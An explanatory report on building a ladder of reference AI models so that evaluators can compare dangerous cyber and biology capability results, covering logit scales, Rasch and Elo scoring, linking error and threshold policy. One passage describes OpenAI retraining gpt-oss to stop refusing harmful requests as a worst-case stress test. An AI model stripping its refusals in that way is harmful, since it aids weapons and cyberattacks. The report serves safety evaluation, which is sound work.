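# Choosing a ladder of reference models for comparing dangerous AI capabilities

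## What a ladder of reference models does

A ladder of reference models is a small set of AI models, ordered from less to more capable in one domain, that several testing organisations each put through their own tests so that they can compare results. The idea comes from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. In AI it applies to dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network or cause other severe harm. AI companies run these tests on new models, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they require extra safeguards, and they use the tests to judge whether a model has reached one.

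Developers already compare new models with old ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer checks, for example, whether a new model scores consistently below one it has already judged safe enough to release. Comparing models from different organisations is much harder. The Forum, an industry body, warns that developers may implement and score benchmarks inconsistently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, adds that company reports often give results from privately built tests with little documentation. Companies also modify public tests. OpenAI, for example, turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, into open-ended ones for its o3 model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes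 Anthropic's remark that its scores are "not directly comparable" to those of METR, an independent evaluator.

### An example with three reference models

Suppose evaluator A tests model X's cyber capabilities on a private set of tasks and reports that X solved 40% of them. Evaluator B tests model Y on a different private set and reports 65%. Nobody can tell from these two scores whether Y is more capable or B's tasks are easier.

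Now let both evaluators run the same three older models, here labelled Low, Mid and High.

| Model | A's task set | B's task set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 53% |
| Mid | 50% | 82% |
| High | 75% | 93% |
| X | 40% | not run |
| Y | not run | 65% |

All three older models do much better on B's tasks, so B's tasks are easier. X's score on A's tasks is two thirds of the way from Low's to Mid's, while Y's score on B's tasks is only about two fifths of the way. X is therefore probably more capable than Y, despite its lower score. The evaluators didn't have to share any tasks to make this comparison.

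Low, Mid and High are reference models (many sources say "anchor models"), and each one's position on the ladder is called a rung. A reference model is a fixed version of a model run under fixed conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, token budget and settings that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's full capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) similarly treats every benchmark result as the joint product of a model, a test and a protocol.

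### Why the scale uses logits

Percentages are good enough for a rough ranking, but they don't reliably measure how far apart models are. In the example, High beats Mid by 25 percentage points on A's set and by only 11 on B's, although the two models are the same in both columns, because B's tasks leave little room for higher scores. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, list this among the faults of average scores, because a rise from 98% to 100% does not reflect the same gain as a rise from 50% to 52%.

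The remedy is to work with odds. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its odds of success are p/(1−p), so a 75% success rate means odds of 3 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and −1.10 at 25%. High beats Mid by nearly the same distance on both sets, 1.10 logits on A's and 1.07 on B's. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 logits, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

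Some evidence suggests that real benchmarks behave this way. Costa compared six models with scores on both MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Each extra percentage point on MMLU went with about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. In logits, the ratio was 0.98, close to the constant shift the example assumes, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate departure from it.

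### The one-parameter model

Logits fit naturally into item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability that a model solves a task as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of success on a task of difficulty 1. Its chance is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, on a task of difficulty 2 and about 73% on a task of difficulty 0. In this report, a capability score is a model's estimated ability.

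The formula is useful for linking, which means putting results from two task sets on one scale, because it can be rearranged so that the logit of p equals ability minus difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the difference between their logits is the difference in their abilities. When one model attempts two tasks, its ability cancels and leaves the difference in difficulty.

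In the example, the second cancellation gives the link between the two task sets. Low, Mid and High score 1.51, 1.52 and 1.49 logits higher on B's set than on A's, so B's tasks are on average 1.50 logits easier. Y scored 65% on B's set, which is a logit of 0.62. Subtracting 1.50 gives −0.88 on A's set, or a score of about 29%. X scored 40% on A's set, which is a logit of −0.41. X therefore leads by 0.48 logits, and its odds of success on any given task are about 1.6 times Y's.

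How far to trust that lead depends on the number of tasks. With 100 tasks in each set, sampling noise in the scores of X and Y alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.29 logits. The reference models' scores are also noisy, so the estimated shift of 1.50 has a standard error of about 0.22. This uncertainty in the shift is called link error. The combined standard error is 0.36, so a lead of 0.48 is only suggestive.

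The arithmetic above also treats every task within a set as equally hard. Real sets mix easy and hard tasks, which flattens the relation between ability and overall score. If half the tasks in a set have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, a model that improves from ability 0 to ability 1 moves from 50% to 61%, a gain of only 0.45 in the logit of its overall score. Evaluators therefore do better to fit the statistical model to results task by task. CAISI (2026) did so in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

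CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts well. Its known weakness is the assumption that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and rejected it on all eight. Sharpness varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Those benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, so the result may not fully apply to cyber tasks, but it is a reason to treat one-parameter scores as approximations.

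### Elo-style points

CAISI reports its capability scores in points modelled on Elo ratings, best known from chess. *AGI-Elo* (2025) gives the expected score of player A against player B as 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the players' ratings. With a task in place of the opponent, this is the one-parameter curve again in different units. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so one logit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points.

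| Lead in points | Lead in logits | Ratio of odds | Weaker model's success on a task that the stronger solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 | 9% |

In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. The 199-point gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions unchanged. Two models rated 800 in different fits may therefore not be equally capable. This applies even to ratings from the same institute, since the charts of overall and cyber capability in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)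 come from separate fits.

### Linking through common test-takers, and its central assumption

Statisticians call the method in the example common-person linking. Masters (1985), in *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*, used it to put 14 forms of a reading test on one scale, although the forms had no questions in common. According to *Equitable Test Equating*, a short account of Rasch's method, candidates don't all have to take every test, as long as some network of shared candidates or shared questions connects the tests. Once the link exists, a new model can take a single task set and still be placed on the common scale, though with a wider margin of error.

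AI models suit the method well. Li and colleagues point out that it is rarely feasible to have every human examinee answer every question, but models can all take the whole test and do not tire or improve with practice.

The calculation assumes that a reference model has the same ability whichever task set it takes. If it does not, the calculation would count a change in the model as a difference between the tasks. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* notes the same problem with human exams, where the design controls for stable differences between people but not for changes in ability between the two sittings.

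A reference model's weights do not change between evaluations, but its elicitation can. Suppose evaluator B had given Low, Mid and High a smaller token budget than A did, lowering each model's performance by half a logit, but had given Y the full budget. B's set would then look only 1.0 logits easier than A's. Y's position on A's scale would rise from −0.88 to −0.38, putting it just above X and reversing their ranking. In practice, CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

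The assumption can also fail because the two task sets require different skills. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes two cyber benchmarks: ExploitBench, on which models turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of hacking puzzles. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the first and 66% on the second, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and 71%. Linking the two sets through Mythos Preview would make ExploitBench 0.36 logits harder, and linking them through GPT-5.5 would make it 1.25 logits harder. This difference is far larger than the noise in the scores. No single shift fits both models, because Mythos Preview is relatively better at ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 is relatively better at CTF-Archive-Diamond.

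On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Comparing the model with the same American models revealed this gap of about six months, but could not show which suite measures capability better.

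### Sharing tasks, or using human experts, instead

Exam designers often link tests through shared questions instead of shared test-takers. They put some of the same questions, known as anchor items, in both tests and use the results on those questions to align the rest. AI researchers also do this. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a reusable set of anchor items whose difficulties the researchers estimated from a panel of reference models, and they can later place new items on the same scale. Sharing questions is riskier when the tests measure dangerous capabilities. Two evaluators would have to exchange sensitive cyber or biological tasks, and every exchange makes the tasks likelier to leak into a later model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that publishing some details of such tests could help malicious users. Evaluators who share reference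 models need to exchange only results. *Common Persons Design in Score Equating* (2025) likewise notes that using common test-takers in high-security human exams removes the risk of exposing anchor items. The drawback is that every evaluator must obtain and run every reference model. The tasks may also not stay secret, since an evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's servers sends the tasks there.

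Human baselines are the other familiar yardstick. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance, especially at PhD level, as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. But human baselines are a weak link between task sets because each evaluator usually recruits its own experts. "Expert level" may mean professionals with a week in one study and graduate students with two hours in another, so Costa asks that human baselines define the participants' expertise and match their tools and time budgets to the model's. The same people could in principle take both task sets and serve as common test-takers, but experts are expensive, and they tire and learn as they go. Human baselines are still useful alongside the ladder, which shows only that a new model is about as capable as some older one. Comparison with experts helps to judge whether that level is dangerous.

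### The decisions a designer must take

The designer of a ladder faces a series of choices, and most of them limit the ones that follow.

1. Choose the domain and the range of capability to cover, including the levels near any capability threshold.
2. Decide how many reference models the ladder needs, given the link error that its users can tolerate.
3. Select the models, and fix the version and elicitation of each, so that every evaluator runs the same thing.
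4. Run them on all the task sets and check that they keep the same order and roughly the same spacing. If they do not, the sets may measure different skills, and one ladder cannot serve them all.
5. Set a rule for placing a new model between two rungs and for stating the uncertainty of the placement.
6. Plan for floor and ceiling effects, the loss of information when nearly all tasks are too hard or too easy for the models compared, and for new models that pass the top rung.
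7. Decide in advance how to refresh the ladder, that is, how to add, replace or retire reference models while keeping earlier results comparable.

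## Which capability levels the ladder should cover

The right levels depend on the decisions the ladder will inform. Many of these decisions come from AI companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. OpenAI's policy sets two thresholds in each domain. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it, and if it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have them even during development. A company about to release a model therefore needs to know whether the model has reached a threshold. Government institutes often want to know other things, such as how fast capabilities are growing, or how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones.

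### Four positions on the ladder

A ladder that serves both purposes needs a model in each of four positions.

| Position of the rung | If a new model falls clearly below it | If a new model matches or passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below concern | The developer can skip in-depth testing in this domain | Compare it with the next rung up |
| Just below a threshold | The model has probably not reached the threshold | Benchmark scores can't settle the question, so deeper tests are necessary |
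| Past the threshold | The model may still have crossed it | Apply at least the safeguards that the reference model needed |
| At the current frontier | The model adds little to what already exists | The frontier has moved, and older risk judgements may no longer hold |

The "just below" rung lets a developer compare the new model with one that was safe enough to release, as described earlier, provided that the released model was safe without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum adds a second argument, which requires a rung past the threshold. A developer can show that the new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards have made safe, and give the new model the same safeguards.

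Neither argument works for a model between those two rungs. The Forum describes more expensive tests for such cases. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has specific skills that experts consider essential to causing the harm. In a threat simulation, people carry out a large part of a mock attack, some with the model's help and some without.

The lowest rung saves effort on models that are far from a threshold. A developer can accept a modest gain in such a model's scores without further testing, because the model would not be near the threshold even if the measurement error were large. A small gain may matter if the model is already close to the threshold.

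### How OpenAI used o3 as a stand-in for a threshold

OpenAI relied on a "just below" rung in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the company wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles.

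The reference model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both domains. On four internal biology benchmarks, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about level on average. In cyber, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. The hardest cyber tests, simulated networks that the model had to break into, did not show any difference between the models, because every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the retrained model had not reached High in either domain, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

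The researchers deliberately made the comparison uneven by retraining gpt-oss but not o3. They expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so its lower scores are stronger evidence that it is less capable than o3. This bias is acceptable when the aim is to show that one model is less capable than another, but it would distort any estimate of the size of the gap.

The reference model, o3, was also closer to OpenAI's High threshold in biology than in cyber. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, calls o3 close to High and notes that it had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. Wallace and colleagues put it well below High in cyber. A tie with o3 in biology therefore left very little margin below the threshold, while in cyber gpt-oss could have beaten o3 comfortably and still been below High.

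### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, includes a rule based on this kind of comparison. Developers who sign it must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a new model, but they can skip this step for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

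A reference model qualifies under three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
- There is no other reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

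- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- Its scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models would materially raise the risk.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can rely on that result for Sonnet, as long as Sonnet has similar safeguards.

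The word "all" makes the benchmark condition stricter than it looks. If a new model is exactly as capable as its reference and noise is independent across five benchmarks, it will score higher on at least one of them about 97% of the time. The code lets developers disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but it also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, and that margin can be large. Suppose both models attempt 100 tasks and the reference solves 50. Even if sampling noise is the only source of error, the new model must solve 38 or fewer, about half a logit below the reference, for developers to be 95% confident that it is no more capable.

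A shared ladder only partly fits the provision. The code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about others' models when it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will rarely meet that condition, so a developer would want one of its own older models on the ladder. The leading open-weight model also belongs there, because under the full *Code of Practice* (2025), developers need not apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

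### Even spacing or rungs near a threshold

Reference models spaced evenly by capability suit people who track trends. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Such estimates match an open model to a closed model with similar performance and a known release date, so the ladder needs reference models across the whole capability range.

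A yes-or-no decision needs rungs on both sides of the threshold. For example, the scale might run from −2 to 2 logits, with the threshold at 0.5 and five rungs on the ladder.

| | Even spacing | Rungs near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rungs, in logits | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −2, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 2 |
| Range where the ladder gives no verdict | −0.5 to 1 | −0.3 to 0.8 |
| Width of that range | 1.5 | 1.1 |
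| Greatest distance from a new model to its nearest rung | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The range without a verdict starts half a logit below the last rung under the threshold, because of the safety margin, and ends at the first rung above the threshold. Moving the rungs closer narrows this range by only about a quarter, since the margin stays the same. Sampling noise also limits how close the rungs can usefully be. On a set of 100 tasks, noise alone will put two models 0.3 logits apart in the wrong order about one time in seven, compared with about one time in fifty for models 0.6 logits apart.

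Evaluators don't know exactly where the threshold lies on the logit scale, only that it is between the strongest model a developer has judged to be below it and the weakest model the developer has judged to be above it. A cluster of reference models that is too tight could miss the threshold, and it is of little use for tracking new models once they have passed it. A reasonable compromise is to space the reference models about one logit apart across the whole range, with one extra model on each side of the threshold.

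The available models may not allow even that. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. If the test conditions were the same, these two OpenAI models are 2.1 logits apart. Designers will often have to fill such gaps with models from other developers.

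### A separate ladder for each domain

Companies set separate thresholds for each domain. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In METR's survey, the most common concerns across policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated AI research is part of the broader risk of autonomy, meaning what a model can do with little human direction.

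One model can be at quite different capability levels in these domains. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology. The next month, Wallace and colleagues placed all existing frontier models solidly below High in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. In December, Axios reported that OpenAI was only then planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. o3 and ChatGPT Agent would make a good pair of rungs on either side of OpenAI's High threshold on a biology ladder, but both would be well below High on a cybersecurity or autonomy ladder from the same period.

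Training can also move a model far up one ladder but barely up another. Retraining gpt-oss raised its biology scores substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a browser better. Neither change helped much in cyber, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures there came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

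The domains may keep diverging. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that cyber operations happen entirely online and that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Biological work still needs materials and laboratories.

A general capability index, which averages scores over many subjects, is better for choosing which models to test than for placing them on a ladder. Its advantage is that it needs only one ladder, and the Frontier Model Forum regards general benchmarks as useful early indicators. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, were about level on both general and biology benchmarks, even though gpt-oss had trained on only half as much biology-related data. But an average can stay flat while one dangerous skill rises, and it can't show where a domain's threshold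 lies. AISI also warns readers not to draw inferences about other capabilities from its cyber results.

### An example cyber ladder

UK AISI's tests offer the best public material for a cyber ladder. They include a suite of narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak cryptography. AISI sorts these tasks into four difficulty tiers by how much experience a person would typically need. It uses 70 of its 96 tasks for comparisons over time.

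| Tier | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The other part consists of cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

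These results suggest the following ladder. The positions in the last column are provisional.

| Reference model | Release | What it is known to do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Gets further in "The Last Ones" than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but was already behind the cyber frontier | Clearly below concern |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About level with DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow tasks | Intermediate |
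| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Averages 16 of 32 steps in "The Last Ones" | Possibly just below a threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | One of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen | Probably past a threshold |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Solves 73% of expert-tier tasks and averages 22 steps in "The Last Ones" | Probably past a threshold |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, and those for Mythos Preview come from AISI. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts, and a newer version finished it in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three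 and six could easily be chance, but the ladder should still specify which version it uses.

The order of the top two rungs is uncertain because Mythos Preview led on one of the two CAISI benchmarks described earlier and GPT-5.5 led on the other. They are best treated as two models at about the same level. Having both is useful, since a new model that beats only one of them may have a different mix of skills.

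The positions are harder to assign than in biology, where OpenAI has judged some models to be below a threshold and others above it. Anyone can already download models about as good at the narrow tasks as Opus 4.5 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and Opus 4.6 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2). Another model at those levels would therefore add little new risk, although this does not prove that the levels are harmless. Among more capable models, Shah reports that Anthropic considers Mythos too powerful for general release, and AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. Both reports suggest that these models reached a dangerous level of capability, but neither is a finding that a model passed a published threshold.

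The ladder has no model between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, where a decision-maker would most want one. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 261 points, or 1.5 logits, on CAISI's overall capability scale. If the gap in cyber capability is similar, the designer should look for a model in between.

The ladder also doesn't reach the current frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all from November 2026, are almost certainly above every rung in the table. The gap would be hard to measure with AISI's existing tests because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already saturated them, according to The Decoder.

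A single position per model may also be too simple. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but falls below Sonnet 4.5 on the range "The Last Ones". AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Until that is clearer, evaluators should report positions on narrow tasks and ranges separately.

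### Relative standing and actual danger

The main objection to using a ladder is that it shows how a model compares with other models, not how much harm it could do. An evaluator may learn that a new model lies between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview without learning whether either of those models could help a criminal gang shut down a hospital. CSIS adds that how much a model helps depends on the user. The same model may be of little use to a novice who lacks materials and training but very useful to a laboratory that has both.

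Relying only on comparison can also let risk rise gradually. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single release being a clear step change. If each release is 0.2 logits above the last, the odds of solving a given task grow 2.7-fold over five releases. Fixed rungs help, as long as evaluators compare every new model with the same rung rather than its immediate predecessor. The EU code appears to have a similar protection. A model that skipped part of the full assessment has not completed it, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one.

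Evaluators still can't tell how dangerous any level is from fixed rungs alone. They have to link the rungs to outside evidence, and so far they have done so unevenly.

**Expert difficulty tiers.** These tiers are most developed in cyber. No model could complete AISI's expert-tier tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview now solves most of them, so its rung means more than "better than Opus 4.6". But the tiers describe how hard the tasks are, not the damage that would follow from solving them. The expert tier of the 70-task set is also so small that one task changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. Cyber ranges are closer to real attacks, but they lack active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

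**Human uplift trials** compare what people can do with and without a model, which comes much closer to measuring danger. CSIS cites two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Better plans on paper did not clearly lead to better laboratory work. Neither result covers the models of 2026 or applies to the cyber ladder.

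In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) find that existing uplift studies have too few participants, lack control conditions and use inconsistent methods. They also warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of safety, and recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. Because uplift trials can take months, they propose using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. A ladder would suit this approach, because researchers could run trials at a few rungs and estimate the uplift of models in between. For now, those estimates would be very uncertain because there are so few good trials.

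**Developers' threshold findings** connect most directly to decisions, but outsiders can't easily check them. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, which it did not share. Thresholds also differ between companies. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers helping novices create known threats, while the nearest Anthropic threshold, CBRN-3, covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds both obtain and deploy CBRN weapons, so a model could cross one and not the other. Each rung's label should therefore name the company and the threshold, as in "OpenAI treated this model as High in biology", and the entry should be blank where no developer has published a finding.

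## How many reference models are needed

A ladder with one model at every logit across a four-logit range needs five models, or seven with an extra one on each side of a capability threshold. Besides covering the range, additional models help evaluators link two task sets more accurately and notice when the link is wrong.

### One model fixes an offset

With a single reference model, an evaluator can only measure how far a new model is above or below it. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, uses this approach in AILuminate, which grades chatbots by how often they respond harmfully to prompts in 12 hazard categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference system as a composite of two small open models. From models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, MLCommons takes the two with the fewest harmful responses and uses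 the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard.

| Grade | Rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference system's rate |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

When the rates are low, dividing by the reference system's rate is almost the same as subtracting its logit, so the boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate correspond to differences of about −0.69, 0.41 and 1.10 logits.

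Grading chatbots relative to a reference system cancels some errors. AILuminate uses AI models to classify responses. MLCommons tuned these classifiers to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so they also flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference system's score has the same bias. If the classifiers doubled the measured rate of harmful responses for every system, the ratios between systems would stay the same. If they instead flag a fixed share of harmless responses, the errors cancel only partly. Suppose the true rates are 1% for the reference system and 3% for a chatbot, and the classifiers wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses. The measured rates become about 2% and 4%, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 2 and the chatbot's grade rises from Poor to Fair.

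The drawback is that every grade depends on one score. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, as Very Good. This grade means that Gemma's rate of harmful responses was less than half that of the reference system. Gemma is one of the two models that make up that system, so it must be the better of the two. If MLCommons had used Gemma alone as the reference, every chatbot's rate relative to the reference would have more than doubled, and a chatbot that matched the present reference system would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor. With a single reference, there is no way to tell which choice is more representative.

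### Two models fix an offset and a unit

One common point may not be enough to convert between two scales. Water freezes at 0°C and 32°F, which gives the offset of 32 degrees but not the relative size of the degrees. With the boiling points, 100°C and 212°F, we can also calculate that a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree. The units of two task sets' scales can differ in the same way if the tasks in one set separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

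The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general capability scale from the research group Epoch AI, has two fixed points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The formula adds a slope, α_b, to the one-parameter version, and this slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

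Benchmark scores alone can't determine the zero point or the unit of such a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, explains that the unit is arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The paper set both the zero point and the unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

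Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no stated uncertainty because Epoch AI defined their values, even though its benchmarks measured both models imperfectly. If luck made GPT-5's lead look 10% too large, the index would still put the two models 20 points apart, and the gaps between other models would be about 9% too small. The other models' intervals include this uncertainty because they describe positions relative to the fixed pair. The uncertainty matters more for models far above 150.

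### A third model can reveal an error

A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so two reference models always appear to give a perfect link between benchmarks, even when the link is misleading. For example, a line through the CAISI scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 described earlier has a slope of −2.8, which would mean that a model loses 2.8 logits on ExploitBench for each logit it gains on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The slope is negative because the two models are close in overall capability and have different strengths.

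If evaluators already know that both task sets have the same unit, two models are enough to detect a disagreement. Otherwise they need a third, which will fall off the line through the first two if something is wrong. But they still can't tell which of the three is causing the problem, because a line through any two makes the other look like the outlier. With four models, they can leave out each in turn and check whether the other three line up. A fifth makes that check much more reliable when the scores are noisy, and leaves four models on the ladder if evaluators have to drop one.

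### Why link error depends on the number of models

Suppose k reference models take task sets A and B, which have the same unit. For each model, the evaluator subtracts its logit on A from its logit on B. If both sets required exactly the same skills, these differences would all be equal apart from sampling noise. In practice each model is relatively better at one of the sets, so

difference for model i = true shift + quirk of model i

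Let s be the standard deviation of the quirks, or how much a model's relative standing varies between the task sets. The evaluator estimates the shift by averaging the k differences. If the quirks are independent, their sum has variance ks². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves s²/k. The standard error of the shift is therefore

link error = s / √k

With s = 0.3 logits, the link error is 0.30 for one reference model, 0.17 for three and 0.13 for five. Halving the error always takes four times as many models.

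Adding tasks reduces only the sampling noise. If a model solves about half of the n tasks in each set, this noise adds 8/n to the variance of its difference. The full link error is then √((s² + 8/n)/k). The table gives this error for s = 0.3.

| Reference models | 100 tasks per set | 1,000 tasks per set | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
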